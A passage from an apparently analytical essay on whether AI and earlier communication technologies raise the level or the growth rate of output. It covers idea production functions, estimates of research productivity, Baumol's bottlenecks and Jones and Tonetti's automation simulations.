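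Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low, mainly because it assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of the exposed tasks. That figure came from a study of whether automating tasks with computer vision was profitable at the time, and the price of a given AI ability has since fallen by a large factor. If firms found it profitable to use AI for all the exposed tasks, the gain over ten years would be 2.9% instead of 0.7%. If the share of tasks exposed to AI and the saving on each task also doubled, the gain would be 11.5%, or about 1.1 points a year. The estimated saving came from experiments with early chatbots, while Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that newer models can complete increasingly long programming tasks.

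Higher estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth are easier to justify as measures of what AI can do than as forecasts of what firms will do with it. Executives in the Yotzov survey, whose own firms have to make the changes, expected a gain closer to half a percentage point a year. Government forecasters have also become more optimistic, and the Congressional Budget Office first added an AI adjustment to its productivity forecast in February 2026, according to CSIS.

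All of these forecasts fall far short of a growth transition. Even at Furman's rate, output per hour would grow more slowly than it did from 1947 to 1973 or during the computer surge. Syverson estimates that earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two, and notes that the gains of 5 to 10 points some enthusiasts expect from AI have never occurred across a whole economy. The task method cannot test those expectations, because it counts savings on work people already do and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

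## When cheaper communication raises only the level of output

Growth accounts measure what an invention adds to output directly, but they are much worse at measuring whether it also helps people find new ideas faster. Faster discovery is the most plausible way for printing, the telegraph or the internet to have permanently changed the growth rate. But growth theory gives a reason to expect that even if discovery did speed up, this would usually raise only the level of output.

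### The idea production function

Economists describe the search for ideas with an equation called the *idea production function*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas that people have already found, and $dA/dt$ is the rate at which they add new ones. $L$ is the number of researchers, which can include a farmer trying out a new seed. The other three symbols describe how the search works:

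- $\delta$ (delta) is research productivity, or how much a given number of researchers discover from a given stock of ideas.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work.
- $\phi$ (phi) is how past discoveries affect new ones. Above zero, each discovery makes the next one easier. Below zero, each makes the next one harder, because people have already found the easy ideas.

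Cheaper communication raises $\delta$. A chemist who hears about a colleague's failed experiment in a day instead of a year is less likely to repeat it.

Output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, $A$, not on the number of ideas per person. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once. In the simplest version of the theory, output per person is proportional to $A$, so the two grow at the same rate.

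### Romer and Jones

Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas:

$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1}$$

In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which $\phi$ is 1. The last term then equals 1 whatever the size of $A$, so growth is $\delta L^{\lambda}$. If cheap printing raised $\delta$ by 50% and the number of researchers stayed the same, an economy that had been growing by 2% a year would grow by 3% a year from then on.

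In Romer's model, more researchers should also raise growth permanently. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that this does not fit the record of industrial economies, which had employed more and more researchers without growing any faster. Jones kept most of Romer's model but let $\phi$ be less than 1.

With $\phi$ below 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Suppose that number grows at a rate $n$. The term $L^{\lambda}$ then pushes growth up at a rate of $\lambda n$, while the accumulation of ideas pulls it down at a rate of $(1-\phi)g$. Growth is steady when the two are equal:

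$$\lambda n = (1-\phi)\,g \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

The long-run growth rate does not depend on $\delta$. When $\delta$ rises, people find ideas faster for a while, which makes $A$ larger than it would have been. With $\phi$ below 1, the larger stock of ideas makes each further percentage gain harder, until growth returns to its old rate. Economists call such models *semi-endogenous* because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth.

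This can happen even if ideas are not getting harder to find in the everyday sense. If $\phi$ is 0.5, each discovery makes the next one easier, but not by enough to keep growth going without more researchers.

### If research became 50% more productive

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, $\lambda$ is 1, and better communication raises $\delta$ by 50% in a single year. Growth immediately becomes 50% faster, then slows.

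The eventual gain depends on $\phi$. On a steady path, $A^{1-\phi}$ is proportional to $\delta L^{\lambda}$, so a 50% rise in $\delta$ eventually multiplies $A$ by:

$$1.5^{\,1/(1-\phi)}$$

If $\phi$ is 0, this is 1.5, a gain of 50%. If $\phi$ is −2, it is the cube root of 1.5, a gain of about 14%. The table compares each economy with the same economy without the improvement.

| Years afterwards | Growth per year, $\phi$ = 0 | Extra output, $\phi$ = 0 | Growth per year, $\phi$ = −2 | Extra output, $\phi$ = −2 |
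|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.00% | none | 0.33% | none |
| 0 | 1.50% | 0% | 0.50% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.35% | 11% | 0.45% | 4% |
| 50 | 1.25% | 20% | 0.42% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.14% | 32% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.05% | 43% | 0.35% | 13% |
| Eventually | 1.00% | 50% | 0.33% | 14% |

When $\phi$ is 0, the part of the gain that is still to come halves at regular intervals:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda n} = \frac{0.693}{0.01} \approx 69 \text{ years}$$

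The extra growth fades slightly faster at first. It takes about 51 years to halve, from 0.5 percentage points to 0.25, according to a formula Jones derives. As it shrinks, its half-life also approaches 69 years.

A level effect can therefore look like faster growth for generations. An economist with perfect data for the fifty years after the improvement would see growth of at least 1.25% every year, compared with 1% before, and could reasonably conclude that the growth rate had risen permanently.

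In a farming economy the process would be far slower. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as population did in Hanson's farming mode, about 8% a century, the half-life would be about 900 years. Five centuries after the improvement, growth would still be almost 30% above its normal rate. Estimates of ancient population are too rough to reveal a difference of that size, let alone its gradual disappearance. (This calculation holds $n$ fixed, although in a Malthusian economy better technology would have made the population grow.)

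In modern economies the number of researchers has grown much faster, so the effect should fade sooner. Jones considers an economy that normally grows 1% a year, but where something has raised growth to 2%. Growth falls halfway back to normal in 14 years if $\phi$ is −2, and in 203 years if $\phi$ is 0.8.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on $\phi$ comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared the growth of research effort with the growth of what it produced, for the whole American economy and for particular products and firms. If $\lambda$ is 1 and growth is steady, the idea production function implies that:

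$$1-\phi = \frac{\text{growth of research effort}}{\text{growth of productivity}}$$

Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or 35% growth a year. But by the end of the period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort had grown by nearly 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2, so $\phi$ is about 0.8.

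For the whole economy the ratio is about 3, which makes $\phi$ about −2. For maize and soybean yields the ratio is 6 or 7. Bloom and colleagues found $\phi$ to be below 1 in almost every case they examined.

These results also count against a more sophisticated defence of Romer's model, because research effort has risen within individual products and firms without a matching rise in growth. In the late 1990s several economists suggested that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. Each product would then have no more researchers than before, which would explain why growth did not speed up. Under this defence, if $\phi$ were 1 within each product line, a rise in $\delta$ could still raise growth permanently.

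Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word, since using it means taking steady percentage growth as the standard. If $\phi$ is 0, a researcher today adds as much to the stock of ideas as one did a century ago, but the same addition is a smaller percentage of a larger stock. This objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't change whether cheaper communication has a lasting effect on growth, because $\delta$ drops out of the long-run rate whenever $\phi$ is below 1.

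Part of the apparent difficulty may come from a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers must have lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from earnings that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Part of their evidence is that people who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed.

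This decline should stop when the share of workers in research stops rising, so it is not evidence about the difficulty of ideas themselves. Allowing for it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. The same correction lowers the ratio for the whole economy from 3 to about 1.6, which corresponds to a $\phi$ of about −0.6.

The estimate depends on how well earnings reflect research ability. In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add some evidence from patents. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. But newer inventors may also have needed more time to learn what others already knew, which would be a real increase in the difficulty of research.

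In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to every American private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen overall but fallen among firms listed on the stock market. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending went with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken.

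Fort and colleagues conclude that other things held growth back, especially after 2002. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, slow productivity growth is a poor measure of how well research is going, and Bloom and colleagues' estimates of $\phi$ are too low.

Patents are an imperfect measure too, because many ideas are never patented and the standard for granting a patent can change. Fort and colleagues got similar results when they counted citations or breakthrough patents, which makes it less likely that firms were simply patenting more trivial inventions.

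Their findings are a good reason to doubt that $\phi$ is as low as −2, but they do not show that it is 1. Romer's result holds only if the number of new ideas per researcher rises as fast as the stock of ideas. Rising patents per dollar could instead mean that $\phi$ is between 0 and 1.

The level effect varies greatly over this range. The table shows how much a one-off 50% rise in research productivity would eventually raise the level of output in each case.

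| | Estimate of $\phi$ | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.8 | 660% |
| American productivity, after Ekerdt and Wu's correction | −0.6 | 28% |
| American productivity, uncorrected | −2 | 14% |
| Maize and soybean yields | −5 to −6 | 6% to 7% |

As $\phi$ approaches 1, the difference between a level effect and a growth effect matters less in practice. A gain of 660% would be one of the largest economic changes in history even if growth eventually returned to its old rate.

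### Communication costs that keep falling

The calculation so far assumes a single improvement, but communication has become cheaper many times. If $\delta$ itself grows at a rate $d$ every year, long-run growth becomes:

$$g = \frac{\lambda n + d}{1-\phi}$$

A steady rise in research productivity therefore does raise the growth rate. With $\phi$ at −2, a rise of 1% a year would add a third of a percentage point to growth for as long as the rise continued.

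Cheaper communication does not guarantee a higher growth rate. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 50-hour week finding and obtaining other people's results. If these tasks take half as long, the researcher can do about 11% more work. A second halving adds 6% and a third adds 3%. Even if communication became free and instantaneous, the total gain would be only 25%, because the other 40 hours of work would still take 40 hours.

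This example leaves out discoveries that depend on seeing a distant colleague's work. Such discoveries could be worth more than the hours saved, but engineers can remove most of a delay only once, as they did with the Atlantic cable.

Computing has no such obvious limit, because faster machines let researchers attempt calculations that nobody could do before. But Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that although a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, people have not become 100 million times as productive.

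### More people in research

Better communication can also increase $L$. Someone who lived far from any astronomer could learn astronomy from a printed book, and a student in a small town can read the latest papers on the internet. If this draws a larger share of the population into research, the number of researchers grows faster than the population, and ideas grow faster too.

Jones makes a rough estimate of how much this kind of change has contributed to growth in American income per person since the 1950s.

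| Source of growth | Points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth, which means more researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only population growth can add to growth indefinitely. The other four sources raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because they have limits. The share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Even so, these four sources supplied more than 80% of American growth for over half a century.

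The figure for research is among the less certain. Jones gets it by assuming how strongly ideas respond to research effort, then crediting a larger research share with whatever population growth does not explain. Nobody has measured how much of that increase came from better communication rather than government money or larger universities.

This process could continue for a long time. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If that share grew by 2% a year, it would take about two centuries to reach one person in ten. Jones expects many of the new researchers to come from China and India, and from groups that have had few chances to become inventors. Women were less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016.

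Jones calculates that income per person would eventually be 44% to 91% higher if economic development made the number of researchers three to seven times as large. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Cheap communication could help increase the number of researchers, but it would not be enough without schools, salaries and laboratories.

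### When more people meant more ideas

Before about 1800, better technology mostly led to a larger population. In 1993 Michael Kremer, whose population series for the ancient world is used above, argued that this created a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, those ideas let the land support more people, and the larger population had still more ideas.

This changes the effect of cheaper communication. By DeLong's rule of thumb, the population of a farming society grows about twice as fast as its technology, so the number of possible inventors is roughly proportional to $A^2$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $c$ is a constant, the idea production function becomes:

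$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta c A^{2+\phi}$$

A 50% rise in $\delta$ now makes all later history run 1.5 times as fast, so what would have taken 300 years takes 200. If writing made people just 10% better at finding ideas, for example, the 5,000 years between the first tablets and British industrialisation would have been about 5,500 without it. An invention could therefore have brought a growth transition forward by centuries without any visible jump in growth at the time.

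In this version, the feedback makes growth accelerate if $\phi$ is above −1, and growth slows down if it is below. The modern American estimates of −0.6 and −2 are on opposite sides of −1, and perhaps neither applies to ancient farmers.

The historical record only partly supports Kremer's theory. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that the growth rate rises in proportion to population. But in Kremer's own estimates, population grew about nineteenfold between 3000 BC and AD 1000, while its growth rate stayed at around 7% or 8% a century on average. The theory fits longer periods better, since growth was much slower among foragers and sped up again after 1500. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that the data are disputed but think the theory captures an important part of what happened.

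Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The theory predicts this order, but there are very few cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

The feedback weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which had happened in much of Europe by about 1900. Since then, higher productivity has mostly made people richer instead of more numerous. The feedback could therefore add to the telegraph's effect on growth only briefly, and it could not add to the effect of computers at all.

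### Did inventions keep growth at 2%?

Jones (2025) suggests in *AI and Economic Growth* that electricity, computers and the other great inventions of the past 150 years may each have kept growth in American income per person from falling below its steady 2%. On this account, if Americans had stopped at the steam engine or at electricity, growth would have slowed as they ran out of ways to improve them. The steady rate could also mean that these inventions mattered very little for growth.

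The idea production function shows how this could work. Suppose $\phi$ is −2, $\lambda$ is 1 and ideas grow by 1% a year. To sustain that rate, the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity has to rise by 3% a year. If population growth supplies 1%, research productivity has to supply the other 2%. A 50% improvement in productivity, spread evenly over twenty years, would be just enough. With another 50% improvement every twenty years, growth would stay at 1% for as long as the improvements continued. The growth rate would show no change, even though it would have fallen towards a third of a percent a year without them.

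This is hard to test because nobody can observe the United States without computers or the telegraph. The growth accounts offer some support, since computing supplied about half of the slow growth in output per hour from 1974 to 1990. But without computers, firms and inventors would have put some of their money and effort into other things, so the accounts don't show how far growth would have fallen.

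Several other explanations also fit steady growth of 2%. For example, the growth could have come mainly from schooling and from moving people into better jobs, with inventions contributing less. It would be something of a coincidence if so many separate changes produced almost the same growth rate for 150 years, but so would a series of inventions that each arrived just in time to keep growth steady.

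The trend is not perfectly steady, either. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) puts growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Over 44 years, that difference makes income about 9% higher, while the generous estimate of the telegraph's benefits to Americans was about 1% of income. A long-run average that can vary this much can't show whether an invention of the telegraph's size had an effect.

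A partial test is whether growth falls when research effort grows more slowly. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, and productivity growth did slow after 2004. Across the rich countries of the OECD, the growth of research fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. But countries also use ideas from abroad, and when Jones adds China and Russia, the growth of research falls only from 3.2% to 3.0%. The match with American productivity may therefore be a coincidence, and the end of the computer surge explains the productivity slowdown at least as well.

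*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) stresses that many of the forces behind American growth are temporary. Education levels among young Americans have risen little since the 1990s. If the share of workers in research also stopped rising, and nothing replaced these sources of growth, Jones's rough growth accounting implies that income per person would eventually grow by only 0.3% a year. If growth stayed near 2% instead, the reason could be new inventions or a mistake in the accounting.

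## Tasks that stay slow: how bottlenecks limit the gains

Computers kept improving for decades without permanently raising the growth rate. The usual explanation is that most other work improved far more slowly, and more computing could not replace it.

### Weavers and teachers

The economist William Baumol described the problem before computers were common. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divided work into two kinds. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so its makers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching and live music, the labour is itself what the customer wants.

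The best-known example is the string quartet. Four musicians need two hours of labour between them to play a half-hour piece, just as they would have two centuries ago. A review of *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, Baumol's earlier book with William Bowen, concludes that there is no effective way to make a quartet more productive in a concert hall. (The 1967 article uses a horn quintet instead.)

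Suppose a town has 50 weavers and 50 teachers, and its people always want one lesson for every piece of cloth. At first, each weaver makes one piece of cloth a day and each teacher gives one lesson. Each weaver's output then grows by 2% a year, while each teacher can still give only one lesson a day.

| Years later | Cloth per weaver | Weavers | Teachers | Pieces of cloth, and lessons | Growth per year |
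|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 35 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 0.7% |
| 70 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0.4% |
| 105 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 0.2% |

As weavers become more productive, the town needs fewer of them, and the others become teachers. The town's growth rate is the weavers' 2% multiplied by the share of workers who still weave. Baumol's formula for it is:

$$g = \frac{r}{1+Ke^{rt}}$$

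Here $r$ is the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector, $t$ is the number of years, and $K$ is the starting number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker (1 in this example). The town's growth falls towards zero, and its output can never more than double, because even if cloth needed no labour at all, 100 teachers could give only 100 lessons. Endless progress in weaving therefore has only a level effect on the town's output.

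Prices change too. Teachers could become weavers, so their pay has to keep up with weavers' pay. A weaver's extra output covers the higher wage, so the cost of cloth stays the same, but a lesson costs 2% more every year.

A slow industry holds back growth only if people keep buying what it makes, and they may stop as its price rises. Baumol observed that handmade pottery had become a luxury and that hardly anyone still built large, stately houses. But families kept paying for education as it became more expensive.

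### American industries since 1948

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus tested these predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Where productivity grew slowly, relative prices rose and output grew more slowly. These industries' share of the economy still rose, which lowered overall productivity growth. Americans evidently bought relatively less of what had become expensive, but the share of their income they spent on it did not fall.

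*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* notes that some economists think productivity in services only seems to grow slowly because statisticians measure it badly. But bad measurement would not by itself explain why so much spending moved to services.

Baumol was also too confident that an industry's technology determines whether it is slow. He put retailing in the slow group because he thought self-service and supermarkets had brought only occasional gains. Thirty years later, retailing was one of the main sources of the productivity boom that came with computers, which shows that an industry can stop being a bottleneck even after decades as one.

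### Infinite software

One slow step can hold back a single product in the same way. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. According to Conversable Economist, the accident helped inspire the *O-ring theory* of Michael Kremer, the economist whose population estimates appear above. In this theory, the weakest part of a complicated process limits the whole. Economists call such parts *weak links* or *bottlenecks*.

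How much a bottleneck matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all. A bicycle factory with a thousand spare wheels and no frames makes no bicycles. The standard formula for combining tasks is:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

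$Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight for that task's importance. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the power $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so a larger amount of a task makes its term in the sum smaller. If the amount becomes infinite, the term falls to zero, but the terms for the other tasks remain and keep total output finite.

The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because the power is then −1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put software at about 2% of American GDP. If software and everything else both start at 100:

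$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{0.02}{100} + \frac{0.98}{100} = \frac{1}{100}$$

With infinite software the first fraction disappears, and $Y$ rises to 100/0.98, or about 102. Unlimited free software would make Americans about 2% richer.

Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in software, which would raise output by 1.8%. Increasing software without limit would add only another 0.2%.

If a task's share of spending is $s$ and people then get an infinite amount of it, output is multiplied by:

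$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table gives the result for different shares and values of σ.

| Share of spending that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.4 times |
| 33% (Jones and Tonetti's figure for all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
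| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The gain depends mainly on how much of the work stays slow. With σ at 0.5, making half the economy infinitely productive doubles output. Raising that share from 50% to 90% multiplies output by another five, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by another ten.

The value of σ matters just as much. In the Jones essay that Conversable Economist describes, automating half of all inputs yields a gain of only 19%, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

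If σ is exactly 1, the gains have no limit. Software would keep its 2% share of spending however cheap it became, and each doubling would add another 1.4% to output. Steady progress in a single industry would then raise the growth rate for as long as it continued. The argument that such progress has only a level effect therefore requires σ to be below 1.

### Computers at 3% of income

Computing comes closest to a real test, because the number of transistors per desktop has increased 100-million-fold since the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti find that information technology's share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take the fall as evidence that σ is below 1, meaning that when computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, but not enough to maintain its share of total spending.

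By itself, though, a low σ implies a much steeper fall. Suppose σ is 0.3, firms use computers only for a fixed set of tasks, and the amount of computing grows 25% a year faster than total output. By the formula, computing's share of income should shrink by about 40% a year, falling from 4% to below 0.1% within eight years. That did not happen, so firms must have been giving computers new tasks almost as fast as the old ones became cheap.

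In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe two opposing forces in automation. The share of income that goes to machines rises when they take over more tasks and falls when those tasks become cheaper. If the two forces balance, an economy can automate more and more of its work without changing its growth rate.

Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, one each, and every product needs all the tasks in equal amounts. Machines then take over 50 tasks, leaving two workers for each of the other 50. If the machines work fast enough to match them, output doubles. When machines take over half of the remaining 50 tasks, it doubles again. Growth is steady as long as machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Aghion and colleagues' version, workers still receive about two thirds of all income even when machines do nearly all the tasks,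 because the few left to people are essential and expensive.

This would explain how American growth stayed near 2% while factories, offices and shops automated so much work. On this account, automation was the normal source of growth. But Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Their example therefore shows that steady growth is possible, but it doesn't explain why automation would be so regular.

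### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, either a machine or a person does each task, whichever is cheaper. Growth in total factor productivity is then:

$$g_{TFP} = g_0 + s_K\,(g_M - g_P)$$

Here $g_M$ is how fast machines improve at the tasks they do, $g_P$ is how fast people improve at theirs, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The baseline, $g_0$, includes $g_P$ and any other source of productivity growth.

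In this model, a firm gains nothing on the day it replaces a clerk, because it switches when the machine and the clerk cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. For private business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine's output relative to a clerk's about doubles in twenty years.

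This estimate required data on the share of tasks machines did in each decade, which nobody had recorded. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool was used to fill the gap. It listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. The results imply that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That works out to firms automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

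They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity would have risen by about 12% in 73 years instead of about 140%. Better machines would have made the automated tasks very cheap, but the tasks still done by people would have limited overall productivity.

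The lost share is smaller for most individual industries, partly because Jones and Tonetti don't freeze automation in them until 1987. It is 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for retailing and 20% for computer manufacturing.

The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms had automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage over people would be at least 0.1 points a year instead of at least 3.6. Jones and Tonetti do not report the lost growth in that case, but their method would then guarantee a loss of only a few percent. They plan to measure the uncertainty by repeating the exercise many times, which would reveal random errors in the answers but not a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

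Their choice of σ matters less for this result. They use 0.3. With 0.1 the loss is still at least 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean productivity would have fallen without new automation.

The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti credited automation with around half of past growth. The 87% figure comes from the late March version.

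### Slow growth or an explosion

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future, automation raises output, which pays for more research. That research improves machines, which then take over more tasks, but bottlenecks slow this feedback.

| | AI continues past automation | AI makes the whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
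| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060 |

"Infinite" here means that the equations break down, not that anyone expects infinite income. The explosion also requires that machines can do every task. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how fast people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume they improve by 0.5% a year.

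In the slower simulation, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether or not machines can eventually do everything. We therefore could not infer from decades of steady growth whether some tasks will always need people.

The slower simulation is also close to the dividing line between growth that settles down and growth that explodes. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula puts the line where about 1.75% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and ChatGPT's answers gave 1.7%. The estimates are much too rough to show which side the economy is on. Crossing the line would change little for decades, because the feedback is so slow.

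### How easily machines replace people

Nobody has measured σ directly for the thousands of tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on research into a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 3% more machines per worker, that elasticity is 0.3.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would make bottlenecks fairly unimportant. But the least precise estimates tend to be the highest, which suggests that researchers are more likely to publish large positive results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies with better methods lowers it further to 0.3, with a 95% upper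 limit of 0.6.

Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks should be lower still. When wages rise, firms can use more machines for tasks they have already automated, and they can also automate new ones. The capital–labour figure includes both responses, while σ excludes new automation. By that reasoning, their choice of 0.3 is cautious. But they also cite recent studies that put the capital–labour figure between 0.4 and 0.7, so σ could be somewhat higher.

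People may replace one another more easily than machines replace people. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 to 0.9 between skilled and unskilled workers in the United States. That is still below 1, but a single σ for the whole economy probably hides large differences between tasks.

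All this is good evidence that σ is below 1 for the changes in wages and prices that firms have faced, but weak evidence about what would happen if half of all work became free. No firm has faced such a change, and the formula assumes σ stays the same however extreme prices become. The table's figures for shares of 50% and 90% are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Working around the slow task

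Firms can sometimes remove a bottleneck without making anyone work faster. In older shops, an assistant fetched each item from behind the counter. Self-service shops let customers fetch the goods themselves.

Recording offers a way around even the string quartet's bottleneck. The players cannot perform a piece in less time, but millions of people can hear it without attending a concert, although some still want to attend. Baumol accepted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity spectacularly.

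Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task but assume that the list of tasks never changes. They count tilling the soil as one task, whether it is done by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. This assumption could make bottlenecks look more permanent than they are. Over decades, firms can drop a task or replace the whole product, so σ is probably higher in the long run than in estimates based on a few years of data.

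Reorganisation takes a long time, though, and is often impossible. American factories took about forty years to make full use of electric motors. Schools have had films, broadcasts and computers for generations, yet most still put a teacher in front of a few dozen children.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat all innovation alike. In their model, a new idea improves every task by a fixed rule, while real inventors have strong reasons to work on bottlenecks because that work is the most profitable. The criticism is fair, but the incentive is not new. Prices in slow industries have risen for decades, rewarding anyone who could speed them up, and many of these industries are still slow. Research aimed at bottlenecks probably makes them weaker than the model implies without removing them.

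Coey also suggests that people and machines may do a task together, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model a better computer doesn't help with a task that people still do. A teacher who uses software to mark homework, for example, has more time for pupils. If many bottlenecks are like this, cheap computing speeds up the slow tasks as well as the fast ones. But American productivity grew slowly after 2004, when nearly every office had computers, which suggests that this help was limited.

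Coey also proposes adding a stock of "digital workers" to the model. This would change less than it may appear to, because the model already lets machines replace people in any task once the machines are cheap enough. Digital workers would matter if their numbers could grow much faster than those of ordinary machines, or if they could take over the last human tasks much sooner.

Speed is also the main issue for the blogger Bayesian Investor, who expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger argues that σ would then stop mattering because people would no longer be the bottleneck. But σ would still matter if energy became the next bottleneck, as the blogger also expects, because it would determine how much an energy shortage held back output. However, people can build power stations much faster than they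 can raise and train new workers.

Both objections are about which tasks will stay slow and for how long, not about the arithmetic of bottlenecks. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

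### Free tablets, books and telegrams

The formula also gives a limit on the gains from the older inventions, if σ is 0.5 and we count only what people spent on each service. If administration used 2% of an early city's labour, making scribes' work instant and free would have raised output by about 2%, because farmers would still have had to grow the barley. Free printed books would have added about 0.1% to English output in the 1550s, because readers still needed tools, materials and practice to use what the books taught. Free telegrams would have added about 0.14% to American output in 1888, because goods still had to travel by rail and sea.

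## Whether the cases count against a knowledge-based account of growth

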